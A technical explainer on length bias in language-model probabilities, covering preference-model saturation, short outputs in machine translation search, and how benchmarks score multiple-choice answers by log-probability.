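*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) checks this more directly by comparing the length and log-probability of many responses to the same prompt, all from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The two tasks are GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and Ambrosia, in which the model turns ambiguous questions into database queries.

At a sampling temperature of 1.5 on Ambrosia, the rank correlation between length and log-probability was −0.82. Much of this correlation came from failed responses. The longest fifth of the samples averaged 2,742 characters, and only 0.5 per cent of them ran as queries, while the shortest fifth averaged 155 characters, and 71 per cent ran. The correlations were weaker in the other two settings, at −0.34 for GSM8K and −0.25 for Ambrosia at a temperature of 1. Among the shorter half of each prompt's responses,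 they fell to −0.02 and −0.06.

The worked example implies a correlation of about −0.94, so it greatly overstates the role of length in those two settings. If length and log-probability are jointly normal, a rank correlation of −0.34 means that the shorter of two responses is more probable about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent in the example. The correlation may be weaker because correct solutions to one word problem don't differ much in length. Differences in predictability between responses, which the formula leaves out, would also weaken it. But D can still be large when the correlation is weak, as the equal-length column of the worked example shows.

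### Saturation of the Bradley–Terry rule

With log-probabilities as scores, the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that a person prefers A with probability σ(D), where σ is the sigmoid function, not the standard deviation. This probability is between 0.05 and 0.95 only if D is between −2.94 and 2.94 nats, because ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Only about 3 per cent of pairs in the worked example fall within this range, or about 10 per cent if the responses have equal lengths.

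For nearly all other pairs, then, the rule predicts that people will agree almost unanimously. The sigmoid is saturated, meaning it is so close to 0 or 1 that further changes in D barely affect it. Differences of 20 and 60 nats give practically the same prediction, even though the probability ratios differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

Such predictions incur a large loss when they are wrong. The usual training loss for a pair is −log σ(D), where A is the response the person preferred. The gradient with respect to D has size σ(−D), which determines how strongly the pair changes the model.

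| D, preferred minus rejected | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss (nats) | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 50 | almost 1 |

If people's choices are unrelated to the model's probabilities, predicting 0.5 for every pair gives an average loss of 0.69 nats. Using the log-probabilities in the worked example as scores raises the average loss to about 30 nats, because half of the near-certain predictions are wrong.

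A pair has almost no influence on training if the preferred response is already much more probable, and nearly full influence if it is much less probable, whether the gap is 10 nats or 100. In the example, if choices don't depend on length, the preferred response is the longer one in about 89 per cent of the pairs with any substantial influence. Each of those pairs pushes the probability of the longer response up and the shorter one's down, though the person who made the choice may not have cared about length.

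Multiplying every log-probability by a constant β below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. With β = 0.1, the standard deviation of the score difference falls to 7.5, and about 31 per cent of pairs get a predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The ranking stays the same, so the shorter response still wins about nine times in ten. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* rescales log-probabilities in the same way to pick a varied set of responses, dividing them by a global temperature. One of its selection methods uses temperatures as high as 500, because at low temperatures it would pick near-copies of the most probable response. At 500, a gap of 50 nats shrinks to 0.1.

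### Shared beginnings

If two responses begin with the same tokens, those tokens cancel exactly. Write z for the shared beginning, and a and b for the rest of each response. The probability that a response begins with z is a factor of both p(A | x) and p(B | x), so

p(A | x) / p(B | x) = p(a | x, z) / p(b | x, z)

If two 300-token responses share their first 250 tokens, only the last 50 tokens of each contribute to D. With σ = 1, D has a standard deviation of 10 nats and the median ratio is about 850, compared with about ten million for responses that diverge at the first token.

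Shared endings don't cancel in this way, because the model conditions every token on all the text before it, so the same closing sentence has a different probability after different beginnings. Changing one word near the start of a response can change the log-probabilities of hundreds of identical tokens that follow. Sharing a stock opening such as "Sure" makes little difference, because tokens that a model nearly always produces have almost no surprisal to cancel.

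### Scoring with a different model

So far, the same model has generated the responses and assigned their probabilities. If one model generates the responses and another scores them, the expected surprisal per token is the cross-entropy. This equals the generating model's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its distribution to the scoring model's. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities.

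For example, Mudireddy and colleagues score a sequence of fair coin flips with their two-token toy model. The average surprisal is about 1.20 nats, the sum of the coin flips' entropy (0.69 nats) and the divergence (0.51 nats). On the model's own text, the average surprisal is 0.325 nats.

If both responses come from the same outside writer, the cross-entropy replaces h in the variance formula, so each extra token lowers the log-probability by more. If they come from different writers, D no longer averages zero. Suppose that the scoring model wrote A and another model with the same entropy wrote B, and that the second model's divergence from the first is 0.2 nats per token. Over 300 tokens, B's log-probability is 60 nats lower on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁶ in probability, even if the two responses are equally good. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 and then scoring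 with the unadjusted probabilities has a similar effect, since the adjusted model is a different writer.

### Models with low entropy

More predictable models produce smaller ratios. Suppose every next-token distribution gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, so that h is 0.20 and σ is 0.64. With the lengths in the worked example, the median ratio falls from about 10²² to 3 × 10⁹. With both lengths fixed at 300 tokens, it is about 40,000, and only 15 per cent of these pairs get a Bradley–Terry prediction between 0.05 and 0.95.

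Long responses can undo this reduction. Yang and colleagues compared models on science and mathematics questions. Two models that write long chains of reasoning had the lowest branching factor, 1.23, or 0.21 nats per token. If responses at roughly that rate average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, the same formula gives a median ratio of about 10⁸³.

### Many wordings of one answer

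D compares exact wordings, but people usually care about what an answer means. Suppose a model answers yes to a question in 60 per cent of samples and no in the other 40 per cent. Each yes is followed by an explanation that has 10²⁰ equally probable wordings, while the no responses have only 1,000 equally probable wordings. Each no response is then about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as probable as each yes response, although the model answers yes more often. This can happen even if all the responses have the same length.

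Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping sampled responses by meaning and measuring uncertainty over the groups. The result depends on how one calculates each group's probability. In 100 samples with about 60 different yes responses, the probabilities of the yes responses add up to less than 10⁻¹⁸, because nearly all the possible yes wordings are missing from the sample. The probabilities of the 40 or so no responses add up to more than 0.01. Adding the probabilities in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1 therefore puts the probability of a no answer at almost 100 per cent. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) rescales this way, but first replaces each response's log-probability with its average per token, which reduces the imbalance. Counting the samples gives about 60 per cent for yes, the rate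 at which the model produces that answer.

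## Why machine translation systems preferred outputs that were too short, 2014–2020

From about 2014, machine translation systems used neural networks that computed a translation's probability token by token, as present language models do. These systems searched for the most probable translation, whereas chatbots usually sample their responses. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so a thorough search often returned a translation that was much too short, or even empty.

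### Beam search

No computer can score every possible translation. As Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems therefore used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of candidates, k, called the beam size:

1. Start with one candidate that has no tokens and a log-probability of 0.
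2. Extend each unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary, including the end token, and add that token's log-probability to the total. Leave finished candidates unchanged.
3. Keep the k candidates with the highest totals and discard the rest.
4. Stop if the best candidate is finished. Otherwise, return to step 2.

A finished candidate's total stays fixed while the totals of unfinished candidates keep falling, so a candidate that ends early wins if it stays in the beam until the others drop below it. In this invented example, the correct translation is "The library opens at nine", and the end token has a probability of 0.05 at the first position, where it produces an empty translation.

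| Round | Best unfinished candidate | Second-best | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The" (0.50) | "A" (0.30) | 0.05 |
| 2 | "The library" (0.20) | "A library" (0.12) | 0.05 |
| 3 | "The library opens" (0.08) | "A library opens" (0.04) | 0.05 |
| 4 | "The library opens at" (0.04) | "A library opens at" (0.02) | 0.05 |

With a beam size of 2, the search discards the empty translation in the first round and goes on to write the sentence. With a beam size of 3, the search keeps the empty translation, which is the most probable candidate by the fourth round, so the search stops and the system outputs nothing.

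In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) use the real example of a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold. The empty translation ranked only 622nd among the first-round candidates, with a log-probability of −10.1. The correct translation's total log-probability had already fallen below −10.1 by its third token.

The preference for short outputs explains why widening the beam did not consistently help neural systems, as *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported. This puzzled researchers at the time because in older statistical translation systems, a wider beam typically found more probable translations, and these were also better.

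### Three length corrections

Engineers had met a similar problem before. Speech recognition and statistical translation systems commonly added an adjustable constant to a candidate's score for every word, to control output length. According to Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Baidu's neural translation system borrowed this word reward from the earlier translation systems. Other groups divided the log-probability by the length, and Google used a gentler form of division. With |y| for the number of tokens, the scores are

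- division by length: log p(y | x) / |y|
- Google's length penalty: log p(y | x) / ((5 + |y|) / 6)^α
- word reward: log p(y | x) + γ|y|

The constants α and γ set the strength of the correction, and a value of 0 switches it off.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives log-probabilities for translations of a Chinese headline about a bombing. The most probable translation was empty. All three corrections rank it below another of the translations, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which has 12 tokens including the full stop and the end token.

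| Score | Empty (1 token) | Full sentence (12 tokens) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −7.91 | −9.60 | Empty |
| Division by length | −7.91 | −0.80 | Full sentence |
| Google's penalty, α = 0.2 | −7.91 | −7.79 | Full sentence |
| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | −7.31 | −2.40 | Full sentence |

The two constants are typical of those engineers chose for other systems. At α = 0.2, the full sentence scores only slightly higher than the empty translation. Another good translation, "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people", has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −10.63. Its penalised score is −8.85, which is still lower than the empty translation's.

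In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first tried dividing by the length, then by a power of the length, before settling on the length penalty above. They combined it with a coverage penalty, which lowers a translation's score if the network paid little attention to some of the source words. They measured quality on English–French development data with BLEU, which scores overlap with human reference translations from 0 to 100. BLEU was 30.3 with neither penalty, at most 31.2 with the length penalty alone, and up to 31.4 with the coverage penalty alone, as high as with any combination of the two. Translations that were too short probably scored badly mainly because they left out part of the source.

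Murray and Chiang tuned the word reward automatically on about a thousand sentences. Their rule raises γ when the system's translations are shorter than the references, and lowers it when they are longer:

γ ← γ + η(reference length − output length)

where η is a step size. The tuned values ranged from 0.35 to 1.20, depending on the language pair and the beam size. Their Russian–English system shows how much the corrections mattered.

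| BLEU at a beam size of | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.9 | 23.3 | 3.7 |
| Division by length | 26.2 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Tuned word reward | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 |

At a beam size of 1,000, the uncorrected translations were on average less than a third as long as the references, and 37.3 per cent were empty. Length therefore explains most of the loss in quality from wide beams, though both corrected systems still lost almost a point at the widest setting.

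These corrections can also favour padding. With γ = 0.6, any token with a probability above e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, raises the score, whether or not it contributes anything to the translation. Under division by length, a token raises the score if its surprisal is below the candidate's average so far. To limit padding, Yang, Huang and Ma describe a variant of the word reward that stops at an expected length, calculated from the length of the source. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) found in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* that dividing by length made their chat-reply system suggest longer replies but made it less accurate when the correct reply was short.

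### Exact search and the empty translation

Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search to find it. They first ran beam search to get a complete translation with some total log-probability, say −12. Adding a token always lowers the total, so the exact search can discard any partial translation below −12, along with all its continuations. It explores the remaining possibilities one branch at a time, trying the end token first. Whenever it finds a better complete translation, that translation's total becomes the new threshold. When no branches are left, the best translation found must be the most probable one.

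Under a Transformer model, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the 2,169 sentences in a standard English–German test set from 2015.

| Search | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length | Missed the most probable translation | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (beam size 1) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

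For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. Ordinary beam search was useful only because it often failed to find the most probable translation. It discarded the empty translation in the first step, before longer candidates had accumulated enough surprisal to become less probable.

Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 30 to 50 per cent of its length. They ran further tests on the roughly half of the test set for which the slower, length-constrained searches finished. On those sentences, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without a correction and 36.4 with division by length, while uncorrected beam search scored 37.0. With the output length instead fixed to that of the human reference, exact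 search scored 37.9. The most probable translation was therefore a good choice among translations of the right length, but a working system doesn't know that length in advance.

### Did the models underrate long translations?

One explanation is that training left the models with the wrong probabilities. Sountsov and Sarawagi noted that standard training adjusts the probability of one token at a time. Suppose the right answer is long and a wrong answer is a single token. Training compares the two directly only at the first position, where it makes the right token more probable than the wrong one. Each later token lowers the right answer's total probability, and the training objective does not ensure that this total stays above the short answer's.

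They tested this on artificial data in which the short answer had a probability of 0.4 and the best long answer had a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, whatever its length. A correct model would always rank the long answer first. Their model did so when trained without regularisation, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small. With moderate regularisation, it ranked the short answer first whenever the long one had more than two tokens.

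Their chat systems, trained on film subtitles and Reddit comments, showed the same pattern. In 21 per cent of the wrong predictions for subtitles and 27 per cent for Reddit, the model favoured the right token where its reply diverged from the right one, but gave the right reply as a whole a lower probability. The right reply had the lower probability in more than 98 per cent of all wrong predictions, so better search would hardly have helped.

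Murray and Chiang give a related explanation, which they call label bias. The probabilities of all continuations of a beginning must add up to 1, so if a model gives the beginning too high a probability, later tokens can't correct the error. An early end token is the extreme case, because nothing follows it. To rank the empty translation correctly, the model must in effect estimate the total log-probability of a full translation before writing any of it.

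Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to the term "label bias". Strictly, label bias affects models that must commit to early tokens before seeing the whole input, and a translation model sees the entire source sentence from the start. Sountsov and Sarawagi made the same point about their own models. But a model that sees the whole input can still overestimate the probability of the end token, so the objection doesn't rule out a training error.

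Better systems produced fewer empty translations. Stahlberg and Byrne also tested a larger, highly optimised Transformer, and 25.8 per cent of its most probable translations were empty, half the rate of the smaller one. The drop is consistent with a training error, but a quarter is still a large share.

### Was the most probable translation the wrong target?

Eikema and Aziz argued that researchers were blaming the models for a fault in the search objective. A model can assign accurate probabilities to translations even if its most probable translation is useless. They trained systems to translate between English and three other languages (German, Nepali and Sinhala), and sampled 1,000 translations of each source sentence. On held-out data, the samples were about as long as the human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter ones.

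Empty translations were rare among these samples. Depending on the language pair, at least one appeared for 7.2 to 29.1 per cent of the held-out sentences, and for those sentences an average of only 1.2 in 1,000 samples were empty. For 3.3 to 37.0 per cent of the sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. An empty translation can be rare and still be the most probable single output. If a model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 and divides the rest equally among a million good translations, the empty translation is about 1,000 times as probable as any one of them.

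As an alternative, Eikema and Aziz used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a number of samples and outputs the one most similar, on average, to the others. A stray empty sample won't be chosen, because it resembles none of the others. They drew 30 samples and used METEOR, another automatic measure of translation quality, both to compare the samples and to score the results. On the test sets for language pairs with little training data, the method scored 26.0 and beam search 24.3. For English and German, it scored 34.4 and beam search 37.1. The results showed that the distributions contained good translations, but the method wasn't a general replacement for beam search.

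The two explanations are compatible. Eikema and Aziz showed that an empty most probable translation doesn't prove that a model is badly trained, but a model can match average lengths and still give the end token the wrong probability at the first position. An error of one in a thousand there would barely change the average length but could make the empty translation the most probable.

### The most probable outputs of large language models

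Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA-7B and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The most probable output was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, 16 per cent with Alpaca and 7.7 per cent with Guanaco. Fine-tuning on complete answers evidently made empty outputs less common. LLaMA-7B mostly gave non-empty outputs to factual questions with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco generally gave empty outputs to open-ended instructions.

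LLaMA-7B's most probable output often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of it. Dividing by length doesn't reliably remove such outputs, because a copy of the prompt can be as long as a proper answer.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model would have this problem if a small share of its training data consisted of the same few bad outputs. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples are drawn from 10 bad outputs, and the rest are spread evenly over the good ones. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, a good one remains the most probable output as long as ε is below 1/3. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, ε has to be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Their measurements fit this account. As source sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but more slowly than the number of good translations grew, so the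 empty translation was more often the most probable output.

Sampling has the opposite weakness. If each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a typical sample has about ten errors, while the most probable story has none. This is why Yoshida and colleagues want to keep searching for probable outputs but exclude the degenerate ones. When they fixed the output length in a translation model and a story-writing model, the most probable texts were nearly always fluent, as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. Exact search was too slow for them to test lengths above 12 tokens.

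*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that the most probable output is a poor summary of a model, but looks for the cause of the bad outputs instead of abandoning the search for probable outputs. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation methods, still lists several competing explanations.

*A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) studied samples from models trained on human preferences. In an idealised version of this training, a response's log-probability under the trained model equals its log-probability under the original model plus a multiple of its reward (a numerical estimate of how much people would like it), minus a constant. Large sets of samples have nearly the same average log-probability under the trained model, so sets with a higher average reward must have a lower average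 log-probability under the original model. Tan and colleagues also found this trade-off in publicly available models.

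## Scoring candidate answers by their probability, 2018–2026

Length affects a model's benchmark results even when the model generates no text. Many benchmarks supply a question and a fixed set of possible answers, compute each answer's log-probability, and count the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. In ARC, a set of school science questions released in 2018, one question asks what the Earth's core mostly consists of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The software places each option after "Answer:" and reads off the probabilities of the option's tokens, without sampling or search. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, calls this the cloze format.

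### Four scores for one answer

Write x for the question, a for a candidate answer, and u for a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" with no question before it. The common scores are

- total: log p(a | x)
- per token: log p(a | x) / number of tokens in a
- per byte: log p(a | x) / number of bytes in a
- total minus unconditional: log p(a | x) − log p(a | u)

An ordinary English letter takes one byte of computer storage, so in English the per-byte score is the same as a per-character score. The last score is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the answer's log-probability.

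The research group EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program. It reports accuracy as "acc" when answers are chosen by total log-probability, and as "acc_norm" when they are chosen by log-probability per byte. A benchmark table that lists both therefore shows the same model outputs ranked in two ways.

Each score can lead to a different answer. One question in the CommonsenseQA benchmark is "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" Its options include the four below, shown with invented token counts and log-probabilities.

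| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Total | Per token | Per byte | Unconditional | Total minus unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 3 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −1.33 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 3 | 6 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −9.0 | 1.5 |
| Coffee cup | 2 | 10 | −7.0 | −3.5 | −0.70 | −7.5 | 0.5 |
| Whirlpool bath | 4 | 14 | −12.0 | −3.0 | −0.86 | −17.0 | 5.0 |

"Cup" has the highest total, "Puddle" the highest score per token, and "Coffee cup" the highest score per byte. Only the unconditional correction ranks the right answer, "Whirlpool bath", first. That phrase is improbable after any question, but this question makes it about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as it is without the question.

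*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that ranking by the total may often amount to choosing the shortest option, as it does here with "Cup".

The per-token score depends on how the tokenizer splits words. If a second model gives every answer the same total as the first, but has one token for "Puddle" instead of three, the per-token score of "Puddle" drops from −2.5 to −7.5 and "Whirlpool bath" moves into first place. EleutherAI leaves this score out of its program because of this dependence on the tokenizer.

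Dividing by bytes removes the dependence on the tokenizer, but it makes the score depend on how long an answer's spelling is. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both answers are single tokens and need no length correction. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.52 and "yes" 0.48, "no" has the higher total log-probability. But "yes" scores higher when the log-probability is divided by the number of characters, because it has one more letter. Gu and colleagues found that some models did slightly better on BoolQ with this division, but they call the gain accidental and recommend using the total without dividing.

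### Competing wordings

"Whirlpool bath" has a low total partly because of its length and partly because a model also gives probability to "Bathtub", "A bathtub" and other good answers that aren't among the options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. Different wordings of the same idea split its probability between them. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 gives "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as a completion of "The bar closed because", and gives "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second is roughly 55 times less probable, though both are sensible reasons.

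Their remedy is the unconditional correction, with the neutral prompt taken from the task. In the bar example, that prompt is the word "because". They first tried using the answer's probability with no context, but those estimates varied wildly, since the models had never learned to estimate the probability of isolated fragments.

The correction has a useful interpretation through Bayes' rule:

log p(a | x) − log p(a) = log p(x | a) − log p(x)

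The last term is the same for every answer, so in theory the ranking depends on how probable each answer makes the question. Every comparison is then between probabilities of the same text, the question, so other wordings of the answer no longer matter.

Holtzman and colleagues tested this idea by reversing the items in COPA, a benchmark of causes and effects. They scored "the bar closed" after each of two reasons followed by "so", instead of scoring the two reasons after "The bar closed because". With the largest version of GPT-3, accuracy by total was 85.2 per cent on the original items and 83.6 per cent on the reversed ones, while the corrected score reached 89.2 per cent on the originals. They take this as evidence that competing wordings are the main reason the other scores do worse, but the results are mixed. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, reversing the items raised accuracy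 by total in four cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. All the scores necessarily agree on the reversed items, because the scored text is identical for both options.

Accuracy across many benchmarks is stronger evidence. The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5 to 86.7 per cent of the datasets, depending on the model. The table shows results on five of them for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The "answer only" column shows the results when the options are ranked by their unconditional log-probability, without the question.

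| Accuracy, % | Chance | Answer only | Total | Per token | Total minus unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

On OpenBookQA, the answer that is most probable without the question is right far less often than chance, so subtracting that probability removes a misleading signal. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the continuation of a short passage, a continuation's probability without the passage is informative, so subtracting it discards useful evidence. Holtzman and colleagues explain that a language model wrote the wrong continuations, which are often so strange that a reader can reject many without knowing the passage.

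Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens may work as well as it does because tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. The number of tokens is then a rough measure of how improbable the answer is without the question, so dividing by it has a similar effect to subtracting the unconditional log-probability. Dividing is cruder because it applies the same correction to two answers with the same number of tokens, even if one is a stock phrase.

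### How far the choice moves benchmark results

The best and worst of the three scores in the table above differ by about 24 points on HellaSwag and 25 on OpenBookQA, so much of the reported difference between two models could come from how their answers were scored.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 10 benchmarks to find the best scoring method for each benchmark. Dividing by the number of characters gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on HellaSwag and for none on OpenBookQA. Their standard therefore sets one method per benchmark. It uses division by characters for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, MMLU and two others; the unconditional correction for OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA; and the plain total for BoolQ and WinoGrande. With these choices, accuracy was on average at most about a point lower than with the best method for each model.

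This makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that the chosen scores measure knowledge best. They were chosen largely because they give the highest accuracy, and BoolQ shows that accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Stronger models can avoid the problem if the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. Each letter is one token and has almost no alternative wordings. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 per cent with letters and 69.0 per cent in the cloze format. Weak models can't yet use the letters. During the training of OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU with letters stayed at chance until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens, although the cloze format gave a useful signal before then. Length corrections therefore matter most for small models and for models partway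 through training.

Researchers still use different scores. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) reports length-normalised log-probabilities for open models on university mathematics, partly so that short options such as "(0,0)" aren't favoured for their length. It has closed models write an answer instead, because their probabilities are unavailable. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing log-probability by the number of characters often worked better than dividing by the number of tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, but that models fine-tuned to output an answer's label often did better with tokens. This fine-tuning made models better at choosing labels but did not reliably improve how they ranked the answers' full texts, so a model can choose the right label and still give that answer's text a low probability.

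*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares a billion-parameter model trained only on English with one trained only on Spanish, using training data that contained the same knowledge. On ARC-Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points when answers were scored by total log-probability, and still led by 4.4 points after the unconditional correction. When the models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 per cent. The paper attributes the gap to some answers being phrased unlike the text a model learned to expect, a problem that none of the common normalisations fixes.

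*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that the right answer's probability can rise steadily during training without affecting accuracy until that answer scores higher than the others. The choice of score determines when that happens.

### Minimal pairs

Linguists' tests limit the problem by matching the texts in advance. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs, tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The sentences in a pair share most of their words and are usually the same length, so *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) ranks them by total log-probability, though it uses corrected scores for the question-answering benchmarks.

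Benchmark designers can also choose answer options that have the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does this with options such as "16-bit" to test whether models can identify the numerical precision at which they run. But options of equal length aren't necessarily equally common in ordinary text, so an unconditional preference for one of them can remain.

Averaging log-probability over tokens can overcorrect for length, even within a single word. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) studied verbs whose plural is one token but whose singular is two. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher average log-probability. For example, a model might give the plural −3 and the two parts of the singular −4 and −0.2, because the second part is almost certain once the first is in place. The singular then has the higher average (−2.1 against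 −3), but the plural has the higher total (−3 against −4.2). *CxMP* (2026), a test of whether models understand grammatical constructions, nonetheless uses the average to reduce the effect of sentence length.

Some comparisons can't have equal lengths. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (Tur, Kamath and Reddy, 2025) compared sentences such as "He sent her a gift" and "He sent a gift to her" by total log-probability. The extra word "to" tends to lower the second sentence's total. As the phrase for the recipient became longer relative to the phrase for the gift, the models came to prefer the version with "to". The length effect favors the version without "to", so it can't have produced this result.

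### When the total is the right score

These objections don't apply when measuring how likely a model is to give one exact, complete response, such as a particular password, a memorised paragraph or a fixed refusal. The response's total probability, including the end token's, gives this likelihood. If a long response has a low total probability, the model will rarely produce it, and correcting for length would give the wrong rate. If one samples responses until an answer from a fixed list appears word for word, the listed answers' total probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, also give the chance that each answer appears first. The exponential of an average log-probability has no such interpretation.

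The usual benchmark total leaves out the end token, so it isn't quite the probability of the complete response. Without that token, an option that is the beginning of another can never score lower than the longer one. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and then continues with ", Texas" with probability 0.9. Without the end token, "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 and "Paris, Texas" has 0.54. If the model ends the response with probability 0.05 after "Paris" and 0.95 after "Texas", the complete responses have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.51, so including the end token reverses the ranking.

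Even an answer's total probability measures how likely the model is to use that wording, while most benchmarks try to measure whether the model knows the answer. Holtzman and colleagues note that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". The low score for "U.S. of A." correctly reflects how rarely the model uses that wording, but it is little evidence of what the model knows about geography.

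### Ranking free responses by average log-probability

Researchers also use these scores to choose among responses that models wrote freely, whose lengths vary far more than those of multiple-choice answers. To select training data, for example, developers collect worked solutions from large models and keep those with the highest average log-probability under the smaller model they are about to train, on the theory that such text suits that model best.

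*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* examined which solutions probability-based selection keeps. Four large models each wrote five solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored all 20 solutions to each problem, and the selection method kept five. The solutions it kept had longer reasoning steps than those it rejected, whose steps averaged about 30 tokens. Total length had a much weaker effect on selection.

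The cause lies in how steps begin. The first token of a step often decides where the argument goes next, so it is hard to predict. In one eight-token step, "But again, only some cases are covered", the log-probability was −6.69 for the first token and −0.53 for the last, with an average of −2.15. A step of 67 tokens that also began "But again" averaged −0.41. If Z is the share of tokens that begin a step, then for any solution

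average = Z × (average of first tokens) + (1 − Z) × (average of other tokens)

Suppose the first token of each step has an average log-probability of −6 and the other tokens average −0.3. A solution with 10-token steps then averages −0.87 per token, and one with 60-token steps averages −0.40, even though first tokens and later tokens are each as predictable in one solution as in the other. A writer could therefore raise a solution's score by merging steps.

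The study tried two corrections. The first leaves first tokens out of the average. The second keeps them, uses linear regression to estimate how the average changes with Z, and subtracts that effect. Across four trained models and two datasets, the first correction raised average accuracy by about 6.3 per cent over the best earlier method of this kind, and the second by about 9.1 per cent. The gains suggest that the preference for long steps had been lowering accuracy. The better result for the regression also fits the study's argument that dropping first tokens discards some information about quality.

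Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern around punctuation in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*. Mean token log-probability rose both as the response went on and as each sentence moved away from the last punctuation mark, so averaging tends to favour long sentences as well as long responses. Their correction subtracts an amount from each token's log-probability that grows with its position in the response, plus another that grows with its distance from the end of the previous sentence. This can overcorrect, because if β is the amount subtracted per position, the average over T tokens falls by β(T + 1)/2, which grows without limit, whereas a token's log-probability can never rise above zero. Among long enough responses, the correction therefore favours shorter ones.

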